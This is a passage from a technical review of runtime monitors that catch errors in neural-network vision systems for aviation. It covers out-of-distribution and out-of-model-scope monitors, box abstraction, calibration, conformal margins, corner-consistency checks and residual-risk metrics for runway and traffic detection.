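Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should aim to reject a network's errors rather than unfamiliar images, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

### Error instead of novelty

If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for an image $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ is the network's answer, the network's scope is the set of images it gets right:

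$$\mathcal{D}_{\hat f}=\{x:\hat f(x)=f(x)\}$$

A perfect out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor accepts every image that the model gets right and rejects all others. A detector gets an image right when its boxes match the true ones at the chosen IoU threshold, with no missing or extra boxes.

There is no clear boundary between familiar and novel images. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, one network correctly classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness as novel would discard about four correct answers for each error.

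They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and none from inside it. They tested it with two networks on each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, every answer on them was wrong, and the monitor rejected all of these images. In most cases it still let through more than 7% of all errors, because the networks also failed on some familiar images. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, it let through more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

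The result depends heavily on the share of images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a network fails on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect OOD monitor catches 94% of the errors. If only 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the same monitor catches 1.6% of them. These experiments used image classifiers rather than detectors, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors.

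A monitor usually has to read values from the detector to catch errors on familiar images, so whatever disturbs the detector may also disturb the monitor. Dario and colleagues use this to explain why their own OMS monitor caught few of the errors on heavily defocused or noisy runway images.

A drone experiment shows a similar problem. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) used a network that labels each pixel of an aerial image as a category such as road, building or tree. Conventional software then proposed landing zones, and a monitor ran the same network on a full-resolution crop of each zone.

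| Images | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82% | 11% |
| Artificial fog | 66% | 20% |
| Artificial motion blur | 94% | 51% |

Fog made the monitor worse at both tasks. Motion blur made it reject half of the safe zones, which would leave the drone with far fewer places to land.

A monitor can predict the detector's errors from the image alone. Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger (2025), in *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection*, describe a process at DLR for choosing low-level image properties for this purpose. They report that a monitor using the chosen properties can improve safety by rejecting both images outside the operational design domain (ODD) and images on which the network fails.

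The two aims can lead to different limits. If the ODD excludes fog, an ODD monitor should reject every foggy image, while an OMS monitor should accept light fog that the detector can handle. Neither monitor would be likely to catch the traffic cone marked as a helicopter, because nothing was wrong with the image's brightness, contrast or sharpness.

### Storing the features of correct detections

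Box abstraction is a simple way to monitor a detector's internal values. The "boxes" are ranges of numbers, not the rectangles around objects. Dario and colleagues build their monitor in these steps:

1. Run the trained detector on its training images. For each object it marks, record the values in its last layer before the output, called features.
2. Discard the features of wrong detections.
3. Divide the remaining features into groups of similar ones.
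4. For each group, store the lowest and highest value of every feature.
5. In flight, accept a detection only if all its features lie within the ranges of at least one group.

Suppose a detector has two features. For nearby runways, the first is between 6 and 9 and the second is between 1 and 3. For distant runways, these ranges are swapped. If the monitor puts all runways in one group, both ranges run from 1 to 9, so it would accept a detection with the values 8 and 8. If it groups nearby and distant runways separately, it would reject that detection because the values don't fit the ranges of either group.

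The second step matters because training data often contain images that the network gets wrong, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out. Guérin and colleagues' classifier failed on 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of such images tend to be outliers that widen the ranges. Discarding these images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of rejections were still justified. The gain was small but consistent across their 54 tests.

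The monitor needs no threshold, but its rate of wrongful rejections depends on the amount of data. If $n$ correct detections and a new one are independent draws from the same distribution, the new one falls outside the stored range of at least one of $m$ features with a probability of at most

$$\frac{2m}{n+1}$$

With 6,000 detections and 10 features in a single group, 0.33% of correct detections are rejected. Dividing the detections into ten groups of 600 gives tighter ranges, which catch more errors but raise this rate to about 3.3%. The rate could be higher on a new runway, because thousands of training detections may come from only a few runways.

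Box abstraction is weakest against learned shortcuts. If a traffic cone has the features that the detector associates with a helicopter, those features may lie well within the stored ranges.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, refine the comparison by taking features from an earlier layer, because later layers may discard whatever distinguishes an unknown object from the known classes. They also compare each detection only with known objects whose boxes are the same size and touch the image border in the same way. This limits the false-alarm rate for each size, which would be useful for a runway that grows from 7 to 140 pixels during an approach. On two standard sets of photographs, the method separated unknown objects from known ones with AUROCs between 0.915 and 0.975. These figures do not measure how many badly placed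 boxes around known objects the method would catch.

### Confidence and calibration

A confidence threshold, an even simpler monitor, rejects any detection that scores too low. In the YOLO family of detectors, the score is the estimated probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the estimated probability of the object's class. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that this score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty.

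Developers can compare the scores with results on test images. A detector's confidence is calibrated if, for every score $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$$

If a detector's scores are calibrated, about 900 of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. But calibrated scores can still be a poor way to detect errors. For example, a detector that is right 80% of the time and gives every box a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold separates its errors from its correct detections.

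Even when scores are useful, filtering by them can remove correct detections. Suppose 800 detections score 0.95 and 200 score 0.6, all calibrated. A threshold of 0.7 lowers the share of wrong detections from 12% to 5%, but it removes 120 correct detections along with 80 wrong ones.

Calibration works similarly for positions. If a network predicts a probability distribution for a coordinate, and $q(\rho)$ is the value below which it places a share $\rho$ of the probability, then the true coordinate $\xi$ should satisfy

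$$\Pr\big(\xi\le q(\rho)\big)\approx\rho\quad\text{for all }\rho\in(0,1)$$

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) adds such distributions to an already trained network. The network marks keypoints, such as the corners of a runway, and extra layers estimate how far each mark may be off and in which direction. The original network stays frozen, so its marks don't change and developers don't have to validate them again. A final step multiplies all the estimated spreads by one factor, chosen on separate data.

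If every spread is 20% too small, multiplying them all by 1.25 corrects them. If the spreads are too small only in fog, a single factor that corrects them will overstate the uncertainty in clear images. Klushyn and colleagues also state that their estimates are specific to images like the training data.

### Disagreement between runs

Disagreement between copies of a network can reveal an unfamiliar scene, as with the landing system's four copies. But the traffic detector splits each camera image into 54 tiles, so running four copies of it would take 216 passes per image.

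Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It runs the network several times on the same image, switching off different randomly chosen parts each time, and measures how much the answers vary. It uses less memory and training time than separate copies, but still needs several runs per image.

Guerin and colleagues tried this on their landing zones with ten runs per crop. For each pixel and category, they added three standard deviations to the average score:

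$$S=\mu+3\sigma$$

If a pixel's score for "road" averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08, $S$ is 0.29. In one version of the monitor, any category with $S$ above 0.25 counted as possible, so a pixel that looked like grass but might be road would cause a rejection.

Dropout made almost no difference to the monitor's performance. On unaltered images, the basic monitor rejected 82% of unsafe zones with or without it, but dropout increased the added computing time from 2 to 35 seconds per image. Guerin and colleagues suggest that dropout may have had little effect because their network had only two layers with it, whereas the theory assumes it after every layer. The result is therefore weak evidence against dropout in general, but a 35-second delay would rule out this version for landing or collision avoidance.

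### Safety margins for runway boxes

Conformal prediction enlarges the detector's boxes by an amount based on the detector's past errors. Zouzou and colleagues apply it to runways because the next network in a landing system receives only a crop of the image. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the crop may not include all the runway's corners, and the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three.

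They compare the detector's boxes with the true ones on a separate calibration set. For each matched pair, they record how far the true box extends beyond the detector's box on each side:

$$r=(\hat x_{\min}-x_{\min},\;\hat y_{\min}-y_{\min},\;x_{\max}-\hat x_{\max},\;y_{\max}-\hat y_{\max})$$

The hats mark the detector's values. Suppose there are 999 pairs and the enlarged box should contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time. Dividing the permitted 10% error equally among the four sides leaves 2.5% for each. The margin for each side is the 975th smallest of its 999 recorded values. A new runway's value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 2.5% of the time. The chance that any of the four sides fails is therefore at most 10%, even if their errors are related.

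The reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive frames from one approach followed by a landing at a different airport are not.

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) acknowledges violating this condition. Its calibration data came from seven runs, and the test flight used a different controller under different conditions. The researchers kept a random 10% of the samples from each run to reduce the dependence between them. On the test flight, 716 of 790 position errors (90.6%) were within the margins, against a target of 90%. This is encouraging, but a single flight gives little indication of how much the figure would vary between flights.

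Like the bound on the detector's error, this guarantee holds only on average, so results in a low sun can be much worse. The margins don't indicate the difference, because they are either a fixed number of pixels or a fixed share of the box's size. A blurred runway and a sharp one get the same margins if their boxes are the same size.

Larger boxes can also be less accurate. If a detector's box exactly matches a runway of 100 x 20 pixels, adding 5 pixels on every side lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.61, below the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues require. Zouzou and colleagues therefore count a detection as robust only if the enlarged box contains the whole runway and its IoU is high enough.

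Finally, the calculation includes only runways that the detector found, so a 90% guarantee on the boxes does not indicate how many runways the detector missed.

### Consistency between frames

Some errors become obvious when a monitor compares successive frames. Dario and colleagues give as examples objects that change category, vanish or flicker, and bounding boxes with an implausible size or position. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a runway 45 m wide spans about 22 pixels from 1 nautical mile away. If the detector's box is 30 pixels wide in the next frame, a sixth of a second later, the aircraft would have had to fly 520 m in that time, so one of the two boxes must be wrong.

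Such rules are easy to explain and verify, but each suits only one application. They also need to allow for sudden changes in the real scene, such as an aircraft emerging from cloud.

A persistent false detection can pass every consistency check. A river that resembles a runway stays in place on the ground and grows smoothly in the image as the aircraft approaches, just as a runway would. The tracker can accept these errors too, so adding a consistency monitor gives little extra protection against them.

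### Checking runway corners against the known runway

A landing system can use the known shape of a runway to run a consistency check within a single image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) from satellite navigation. A receiver that measures its distance to more satellites than it needs can check whether the distances are all consistent with one position. The landing system similarly checks whether the four corners of a runway are consistent with one position.

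Its network receives a crop of 224 x 224 pixels and produces a heat map for each corner. The estimated position is the average of all positions in the map, weighted by their heat, which makes it more precise than the map's coarse grid. The network also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. In training, the usual penalty for an error $e$ in one coordinate is

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

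This is smallest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict larger uncertainties for more difficult images.

The monitor then takes four steps:

1. Find the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where the real corners would appear in the image from there.
3. Take the differences from the predicted corners, called residuals, and remove any part that a small change in position or attitude could explain.
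4. Divide each remaining residual $r_i$ by its predicted standard deviation and add up the squares.

The result is the test statistic

$$T=\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are independent and follow the predicted normal distributions, $T$ has a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of coordinates minus the six values for position and attitude, so four corners give $8-6=2$. With two degrees of freedom, the threshold for a false-alarm rate $p$ is $-2\ln p$, which is 9.2 for a rate of 1%.

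The test depends on good uncertainty estimates. Suppose the squared residuals add up to 16 square pixels. If every $\sigma$ is 1 pixel, $T$ is 16 and the monitor rejects the result. If every $\sigma$ is 2 pixels, $T$ is 4 and the monitor accepts the same corners.

Valentin and colleagues trained and tested the system on LARD images, using 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. Three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pixels, and all ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The version they used for the monitor gave uncertainties that were slightly too small, and increasing them by about 20% would have calibrated them on the validation images. Without that correction, the 1% false-alarm rate could rise to about 4%, or one false alarm every 4 seconds at six images a second.

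In their formula, a larger $\sigma$ makes $T$ smaller, so overestimating the uncertainty lets more faults through. This contradicts their claim that a slight overestimate is the safer mistake because it keeps the monitor sensitive to faults.

The accuracy figures may also be optimistic because the team divided the images at random, so the same runway can appear in both sets. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) used a different network on LARD 2.0 and measured a mean error of 1.6 pixels in training but 4.4 in testing (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*). They note that errors above 2 pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach.

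The 2025 study tested the monitor by adding a common fault to the results for all validation images, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The resulting values of $T$ were clearly separate from those without the fault, because no aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones. The test covered one large fault of a fixed size, so it does not show how small an error the monitor can catch.

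### Faults that leave small residuals

The monitor cannot catch corner errors that look like a change in the aircraft's position or attitude. Let the matrix $H$ describe how the corners move in the image when position and attitude change slightly. If the corner errors have the form $H\delta$ for some such change $\delta$, the third step removes them completely:

$$(I-HH^{\dagger})\,H\delta=0$$

Here $H^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $H$, so $HH^{\dagger}$ extracts the part of the error that a change in position or attitude can explain. Four corners have eight coordinates, so errors can occur in eight independent directions. Six of these match a change in position or attitude, and only the other two leave a residual. If errors are random and similar in size in every direction, the monitor cannot detect three quarters of the squared error on average. With eight keypoints, this share falls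 to 6/16, or 38%.

Suppose all four corners are 5 pixels too far to the left. For a camera like the one in LARD 2.0, this looks almost the same as turning the aircraft by 0.3 degrees. If the errors spread the corners apart exactly as moving 150 m closer would, the position estimate is wrong by 150 m but the residuals are zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated.

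Choosing the wrong runway could have the same effect. If the network marks a parallel runway of the same size 400 m away, the corners fit perfectly, but the position estimate is 400 m off to one side. About 64% of LARD 2.0 images come from airports with parallel runways. In the 2026 study, a coloured block in the corner of each of these images indicates which runway the network should mark. Comparing the estimate with satellite positioning could catch an error this large, but the landing system's self-check would then depend on satellite positioning.

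Klushyn and colleagues found that keypoint errors in everyday photographs included more large outliers than expected under a normal distribution. If the same is true of runway corners, a threshold that assumes normally distributed errors and is set to make false alarms very rare would produce more of them than planned.

### When the detector reports nothing

A missed aircraft is the hardest error to catch because most of these checks only work on objects the detector has found. Box abstraction uses a detected object's features, a confidence threshold uses its score, and conformal prediction enlarges its bounding box. If a traffic detector misses an aircraft above a forest, it returns an empty list, as it would if no aircraft were there.

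When the aircraft's position indicates that a runway should be in view, a landing system's monitor can treat an empty result as a detector failure. A traffic detector's monitor has no comparable information about whether another aircraft should be in view. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 contains an aircraft and the detector misses one aircraft in ten. Of 100,000 images, it misses the aircraft in 10 and correctly reports nothing in about 99,900. Rejecting every empty result would catch all 10 misses, but it would also reject the 99,900 correct results and make the system useless.

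The 2026 landing study by Valentin and colleagues shows how a monitor can make use of the expected runway. They break down the network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges or markings. The monitor rejects an image by default and accepts it only if enough of the right patterns are active:

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j\beta_j a_j\Big),\qquad b\le 0,\;\beta_j\ge 0$$

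Here $a_j$ is 1 if pattern $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, the weights $b$ and $\beta_j$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. The monitor used only about 34 patterns and separated crops with a runway from crops without one at an AUROC of 0.96.

This test measured whether the monitor could detect a missing runway, not whether it could detect badly placed corners on a visible one. The method also does not transfer easily to traffic detection, where an absence of aircraft patterns is normal.

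When a detector misses an aircraft, its internal data may still contain evidence of it. Detectors score many possible objects and discard those below a threshold, so a monitor could flag an area that scored 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5. Like lowering the threshold, this can cause false alarms, because clouds and buildings can produce such scores too. Dario and colleagues mention another option, a false negative detector for traffic signs, which uses a network's internal features to predict that it has missed a sign. Developers need examples of missed objects to train such a monitor, and it may not recognise misses with causes absent from those examples.

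Running several copies of a detector can also help, because one copy may find an aircraft that the others miss. If each of four copies missed 10% of aircraft independently, all four would miss the same aircraft only 1 time in 10,000. But if 5% of aircraft are too faint for any copy to find, adding copies can't reduce the miss rate below 5%. Finding those aircraft requires another source of information, such as a different sensor or a radio signal from the aircraft.

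## How much risk the monitors remove and what they cost

A monitor helps when it rejects an image that the detector gets wrong, and it costs something when it rejects an image that the detector gets right. Three metrics measure these effects. For a test with $n$ images, they are

$$\text{safety gain}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{n}$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong, accepted}}}{n}$$

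$$\text{availability cost}=\frac{n_{\text{right, rejected}}}{n}$$

The first two metrics add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor, because the monitor either rejects or accepts each image the detector gets wrong. A perfect monitor would have a safety gain equal to that error rate and score zero on the other two metrics.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, originally defined the metrics over everything that happens after an image, up to the end of the flight or drive. Let $S$ be the total safety score for that period and $M$ the total score for progress with the mission. The subscript $\hat f$ stands for the detector alone, $\hat f,m$ for the detector with its monitor, and $f$ for a detector that is always right. Averaged over the operating domain, the metrics are then

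$$\text{safety gain}=\mathbb{E}\big[S_{\hat f,m}-S_{\hat f}\big]$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\mathbb{E}\big[S_f-S_{\hat f,m}\big]$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\mathbb{E}\big[M_{\hat f}-M_{\hat f,m}\big]$$

With this definition, the safety gain can be negative, because rejecting an image may put the aircraft in more danger than using it. Errors can also have different weights. For a car, overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than overlooking one on the road.

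Nobody can calculate the rest of a flight exactly for every image, so practical versions simplify. Dario and colleagues score each image separately, as in the first three formulas. This treats every rejection as safe and gives every error the same weight, so a runway box with an IoU of 0.69 counts as much as a missing box.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained YOLOv5-n, the smallest detector in its family, on their runway images for 20 epochs. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each containing exactly one of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. They left out the dataset's real footage because the detector had learned only from synthetic images. Because such a small model, trained and tested on synthetic images, does not represent a product, its results are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting error rates in service.

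The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images, where an image counted as wrong if it had a missed or false detection at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

Three monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor first checked the approach cone, then the OOD monitor applied four image metrics. If both accepted the image, the detector processed it, and the OMS monitor checked the detections by box abstraction.

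Together, the three monitors reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, at an availability cost of 0.311. The detector was wrong on about 447 images, of which the monitors rejected 215 and accepted 232. They also rejected about 688 of the 1,765 images that the detector handled correctly, more than three for every error they caught.

### Errors among the accepted images

Any monitor can lower the residual hazard by rejecting more images. One that rejected half of them at random would halve it. The pilot or autopilot uses only the accepted images, so the error rate among those also matters:

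$$\text{error rate among accepted images}=\frac{\text{residual hazard}}{1-\text{safety gain}-\text{availability cost}}$$

Dario and colleagues do not report this rate. The last three columns of the table are arithmetic on their results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
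| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 23% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 20% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 20% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 35% | 37% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 28% | 37% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27% | 35% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 48% | 17.7% |

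Using all three monitors almost halves the residual hazard but lowers the error rate among accepted images only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting the same share of images (41%) at random would have left a residual hazard of about 0.120, which is about 0.015 higher than with the monitors, a difference of 32 of the 2,212 images.

Most of that advantage comes from the OMS monitor, which rejects 11% of images but 20% of errors. The OOD monitor rejects 19% of images and 20% of errors, so it is hardly better than random rejection on undamaged images, and the difference of about five images could easily be chance. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two lowers the residual hazard from 0.127 to 0.105, but the error rate among accepted images stays about the same because errors are about as common among the extra images it rejects as among those that remain.

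Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. The combined gain is 0.097, which is 76% of the 0.127 sum. But three monitors that rejected the same shares of images at random would have a combined gain of 0.086, which is 85% of their 0.101 sum. Nearly additive gains therefore show that the monitors reject largely different images, but don't show that each monitor finds its own kind of error.

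The ODD monitor would probably reduce availability less in service, because an aircraft on a normal approach would mostly stay inside the cone. But the other two monitors wrongfully reject 19% of the test images inside the cone, which is more than one image per second for a camera taking six a second. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability their monitors achieve is too low for safety-critical systems.

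### Damaged images

In the second experiment, Dario and colleagues ran the OOD and OMS monitors on the 15 damaged versions of each test image, one for each combination of five kinds of damage and three severities. The table shows the OOD monitor's results for six of the 15 combinations. The last two columns are again calculated from the published figures.

| Damage and severity | Error rate without a monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
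|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 31.9% | 0.000 | 0.679 | 99.8% | Too few accepted |
| Brightness, 1 | 28.1% | 0.043 | 0.572 | 81% | 22.6% |
| Defocus blur, 1 | 24.6% | 0.173 | 0.267 | 34% | 26.2% |
| Fog, 2 | 26.1% | 0.062 | 0.587 | 79% | 29.0% |
| Frosted blur, 2 | 38.6% | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19% | 40.6% |
| Frosted blur, 3 | 40.7% | 0.124 | 0.433 | 72% | 43.8% |

With the lightest noise, the residual hazard is near zero because the monitor rejects 99.8% of the images. The detector was right on 68% of them, so the monitor also discards almost all of the detector's usable output.

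With frosted blur at severity 2, the monitor rejects only 19% of the images and leaves a residual hazard of 0.327. The error rate on the accepted images is 40.6%, slightly higher than the 38.6% without the monitor. The monitor also rejects 19% of undamaged images, so it may be rejecting the same unusual scenes in both sets rather than detecting the blur.

The OOD monitor accepted more than 5% of the images in eight of the 15 sets. In six of those eight, the vision system's error rate was at least as high on the accepted images as on the full set. The monitor is good at rejecting whole categories of damaged images, such as noisy ones, but poor at separating the images the vision system gets right from those it gets wrong within a category.

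Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such damage because it is relatively rare in practice. That is reasonable for average availability: if 1% of images were noisy, rejecting them all would reduce availability by at most one percentage point. But fog or a camera fault usually affects many images in a row, so the aircraft could lose guidance for a whole approach.

The OMS monitor did worse than random rejection on heavy noise. At the highest severity, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor rejected 46% of the images the detector got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because noise mainly makes the detector miss runways, and this monitor cannot catch misses. When the detector does find the runway, noise may change its features enough to cause a rejection.

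Dario and colleagues therefore recommend letting the OOD monitor filter out damaged images first. This works for noise, but with frosted blur at severity 2, the two monitors together still left a residual hazard of 0.275. A larger detector might give quite different results, since Guerin and colleagues stress that these metrics describe a monitor only for one model and operating domain.

### From single images to encounters

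Since a tracker can bridge a few missed detections, what matters more to the aircraft is how often the detector misses the runway several times in a row. Suppose it misses the runway in 20% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is

$$0.2^5=0.00032$$

If the same cause always persists through all five images, the probability is 0.2, or 625 times as high. A test on separate images cannot distinguish these cases, because both have the same error rate per image.

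Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how often their tracker would lose a runway, assuming for simplicity that the detector's misses are independent from one image to the next. In their example, the detector misses the runway in 10% of images and the tracker drops it after five misses in a row. Over five minutes, or 1,800 images, the probability of at least one loss is about 1.6%. If the tracker instead drops the runway after ten misses in a row, the probability falls to about 1.6 in 10 million. With a miss rate of 20% and the five-miss limit, the same calculation gives a 37% chance of at least one loss. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to include correlations between images.

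They measured such correlations for their second network, which estimates the runway's geometry. If $\rho(t)$ is the correlation between errors $t$ images apart, the integrated autocorrelation time, in images, is

$$\tau=1+2\sum_{t\ge 1}\rho(t)$$

Averaged over the real approaches in the training data, two images had to be 2.7 to 3.5 seconds apart for their errors to be roughly uncorrelated, depending on which of the five geometric values was measured. At six images a second, that is 16 to 21 images, whereas five images in a row span less than a second. A one-minute approach has 360 images, but for estimating an average error they are worth only about 20 independent ones. The required gap also varies between approaches. In one example from the validation data, it ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds, depending on the value.

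These are errors in runway geometry, so they don't directly show how missed detections are correlated. They do suggest how large the effect could be. Suppose misses have an autocorrelation time of 3 seconds, or 18 images, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further image. That factor is then 17/19, or about 0.89. With a miss rate of 20%, the probability that another miss follows a miss is

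$$0.2+0.8\times 0.89\approx 0.92$$

The probability of five misses in a row is then about $0.2\times 0.92^4\approx 0.14$, compared with 0.00032 if misses were independent. For ten in a row, it is about 0.09, compared with 1 in 10 million. Setting the tracker to tolerate more consecutive misses would therefore help far less than the independent calculation suggests.

The same uncertainty applies to the three monitors, which together accept 52% of the detector's errors on undamaged images. If their decisions were independent from one image to the next, they would accept a run of five errors 4% of the time, compared with 52% if they always made the same decision on all five. Consecutive images look much alike, so the true figure is probably nearer 52%.

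Wrongful rejections can also delay the start of a track. The landing system's tracker needs several consecutive detections before it locks on to a runway. If it needs $k$ in a row and each image is unusable with probability $p$, the average number of images it takes is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that the tracker needs an average of 5.84 images, or just under a second, to lock on when $k=5$ and $p=5\%$. At the 20.2% error rate from the runway experiment, it would need about 10 images, or 1.7 seconds. With all three monitors, only 48.7% of images are right and accepted. If a rejected image interrupts the sequence, the average rises to about 69 images, or 11.5 seconds. This again assumes that images are independent. If rejections persist, the tracker might lock on quickly in one approach and not at all in another.

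### The parts of the residual risk

An error that the monitor accepts does not always cause an accident, and a rejection can itself be unsafe. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses bow-tie diagrams to connect the causes of a hazard to its possible consequences. Its example is a neural network that tracks the runway centreline while an aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway, at dusk and in low visibility. The hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. Obscured markings are one possible cause, and the consequence is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. The diagram covers only these operating conditions, and other conditions need their own diagrams.

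The risk of a monitored detector can similarly be written as a sum over conditions $c$, such as clear air or a low sun:

$$\text{risk per image}=\sum_c e_c\,\big(d_c\,m_c\,h_c+q_c\,r_c\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning in condition $c$ |
|---|---|
| $e_c$, exposure | Share of all images taken in this condition |
| $d_c$, detector failure | Share of these images that the detector gets wrong |
| $m_c$, monitor miss | Share of the wrong images that the monitor accepts |
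| $h_c$, harm from an accepted error | Probability that an accepted error leads to an accident |
| $q_c$, rejection | Share of these images that the monitor rejects, rightly or wrongly |
| $r_c$, failed recovery | Probability that a rejection leads to an accident |

The product $d_c m_c$ is the residual hazard in that condition, and $q_c$ is the safety gain plus the availability cost.

Multiplying a detector's error rate by the share of errors its monitor accepts can understate the risk if the two figures come from different conditions. Suppose 95% of images show clear air, where the detector is wrong on 1% and the monitor accepts half of those errors. The other 5% show a low sun, where the detector is wrong on half the images and the monitor accepts 90% of the errors. Accepted errors then make up 2.7% of all images. Multiplying the overall error rate of 3.45% by the 50% acceptance rate from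 clear air gives only 1.7%.

The formula also shows when a monitor reduces risk at all. Within one condition, the harm it prevents must exceed the harm from failed recoveries, which means

$$\frac{r}{h}<\frac{\text{safety gain}}{\text{safety gain}+\text{availability cost}}$$

For the three runway monitors together, the right-hand side is 0.097/0.408, or about 24%, so a rejection must be less than about a quarter as likely to cause an accident as an accepted error. For the OMS monitor alone, the limit is 38%. Both limits are probably easy to meet in clear weather if a pilot can see the runway and take over.

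It is much harder to meet if the aircraft has no other source of guidance. The FAA's 2026 study considers a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to align an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown. Each camera has its own neural network and an input filter that rejects unusual images. The study rates the loss of all three outputs as catastrophic, the same severity as misleading output. Fog could make all three filters reject their images at once, and $r$ might then be close to $h$.

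Detector failure has the most evidence of any term in the formula, although much of it comes from synthetic images. Collecting and labeling real images takes a lot of flight time and labor. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that capturing a million images at six per second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

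The runway experiment measured the monitor miss rate only for one small detector on single images. The rate was 52% on undamaged images with all three monitors, and between 0% and 71% on damaged images with the OOD and OMS monitors. Cima and colleagues expect an OOD monitor to undergo statistical analysis similar to the detector's. This becomes harder as the detector improves, because only images the detector gets wrong can reveal a monitor miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors requires about 300 independent images that the detector gets wrong, and the monitor must reject all of them. If the detector is wrong on 1 image in 1,000, finding that many takes about 300,000 test images.

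The FAA study expects some wrong outputs to get past the input filter, because the network may fail on an ordinary image that it has not seen before. It relies on the flight management system to catch such errors. One requirement is that this system report a failure if the three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check will miss a mistake that all three networks make together, because their outputs will still agree.

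These experiments did not measure exposure. Dario and colleagues assume that damaged images are rare, but their test set contains equal numbers of damaged and undamaged images, so it cannot show how often an aircraft encounters damaged ones. The ViSafe tests measured a complete avoidance system, so they do not separately measure the harm from an accepted error.

None of these experiments measured failed recovery either, and the DLR team's monitors were not connected to the autopilot. Cima and colleagues warn that defining a recovery strategy may be the hardest part of the design. They also point out that even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that the system detects its failures, however frequent, and not that it performs its function.

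## What the aircraft does when an image is rejected

Rejecting an image makes a flight safer only if the aircraft has a better option than using it. Its options depend on whether a pilot is on board, whether another sensor can detect the same hazard, and how much time is left.

### What a warning is worth

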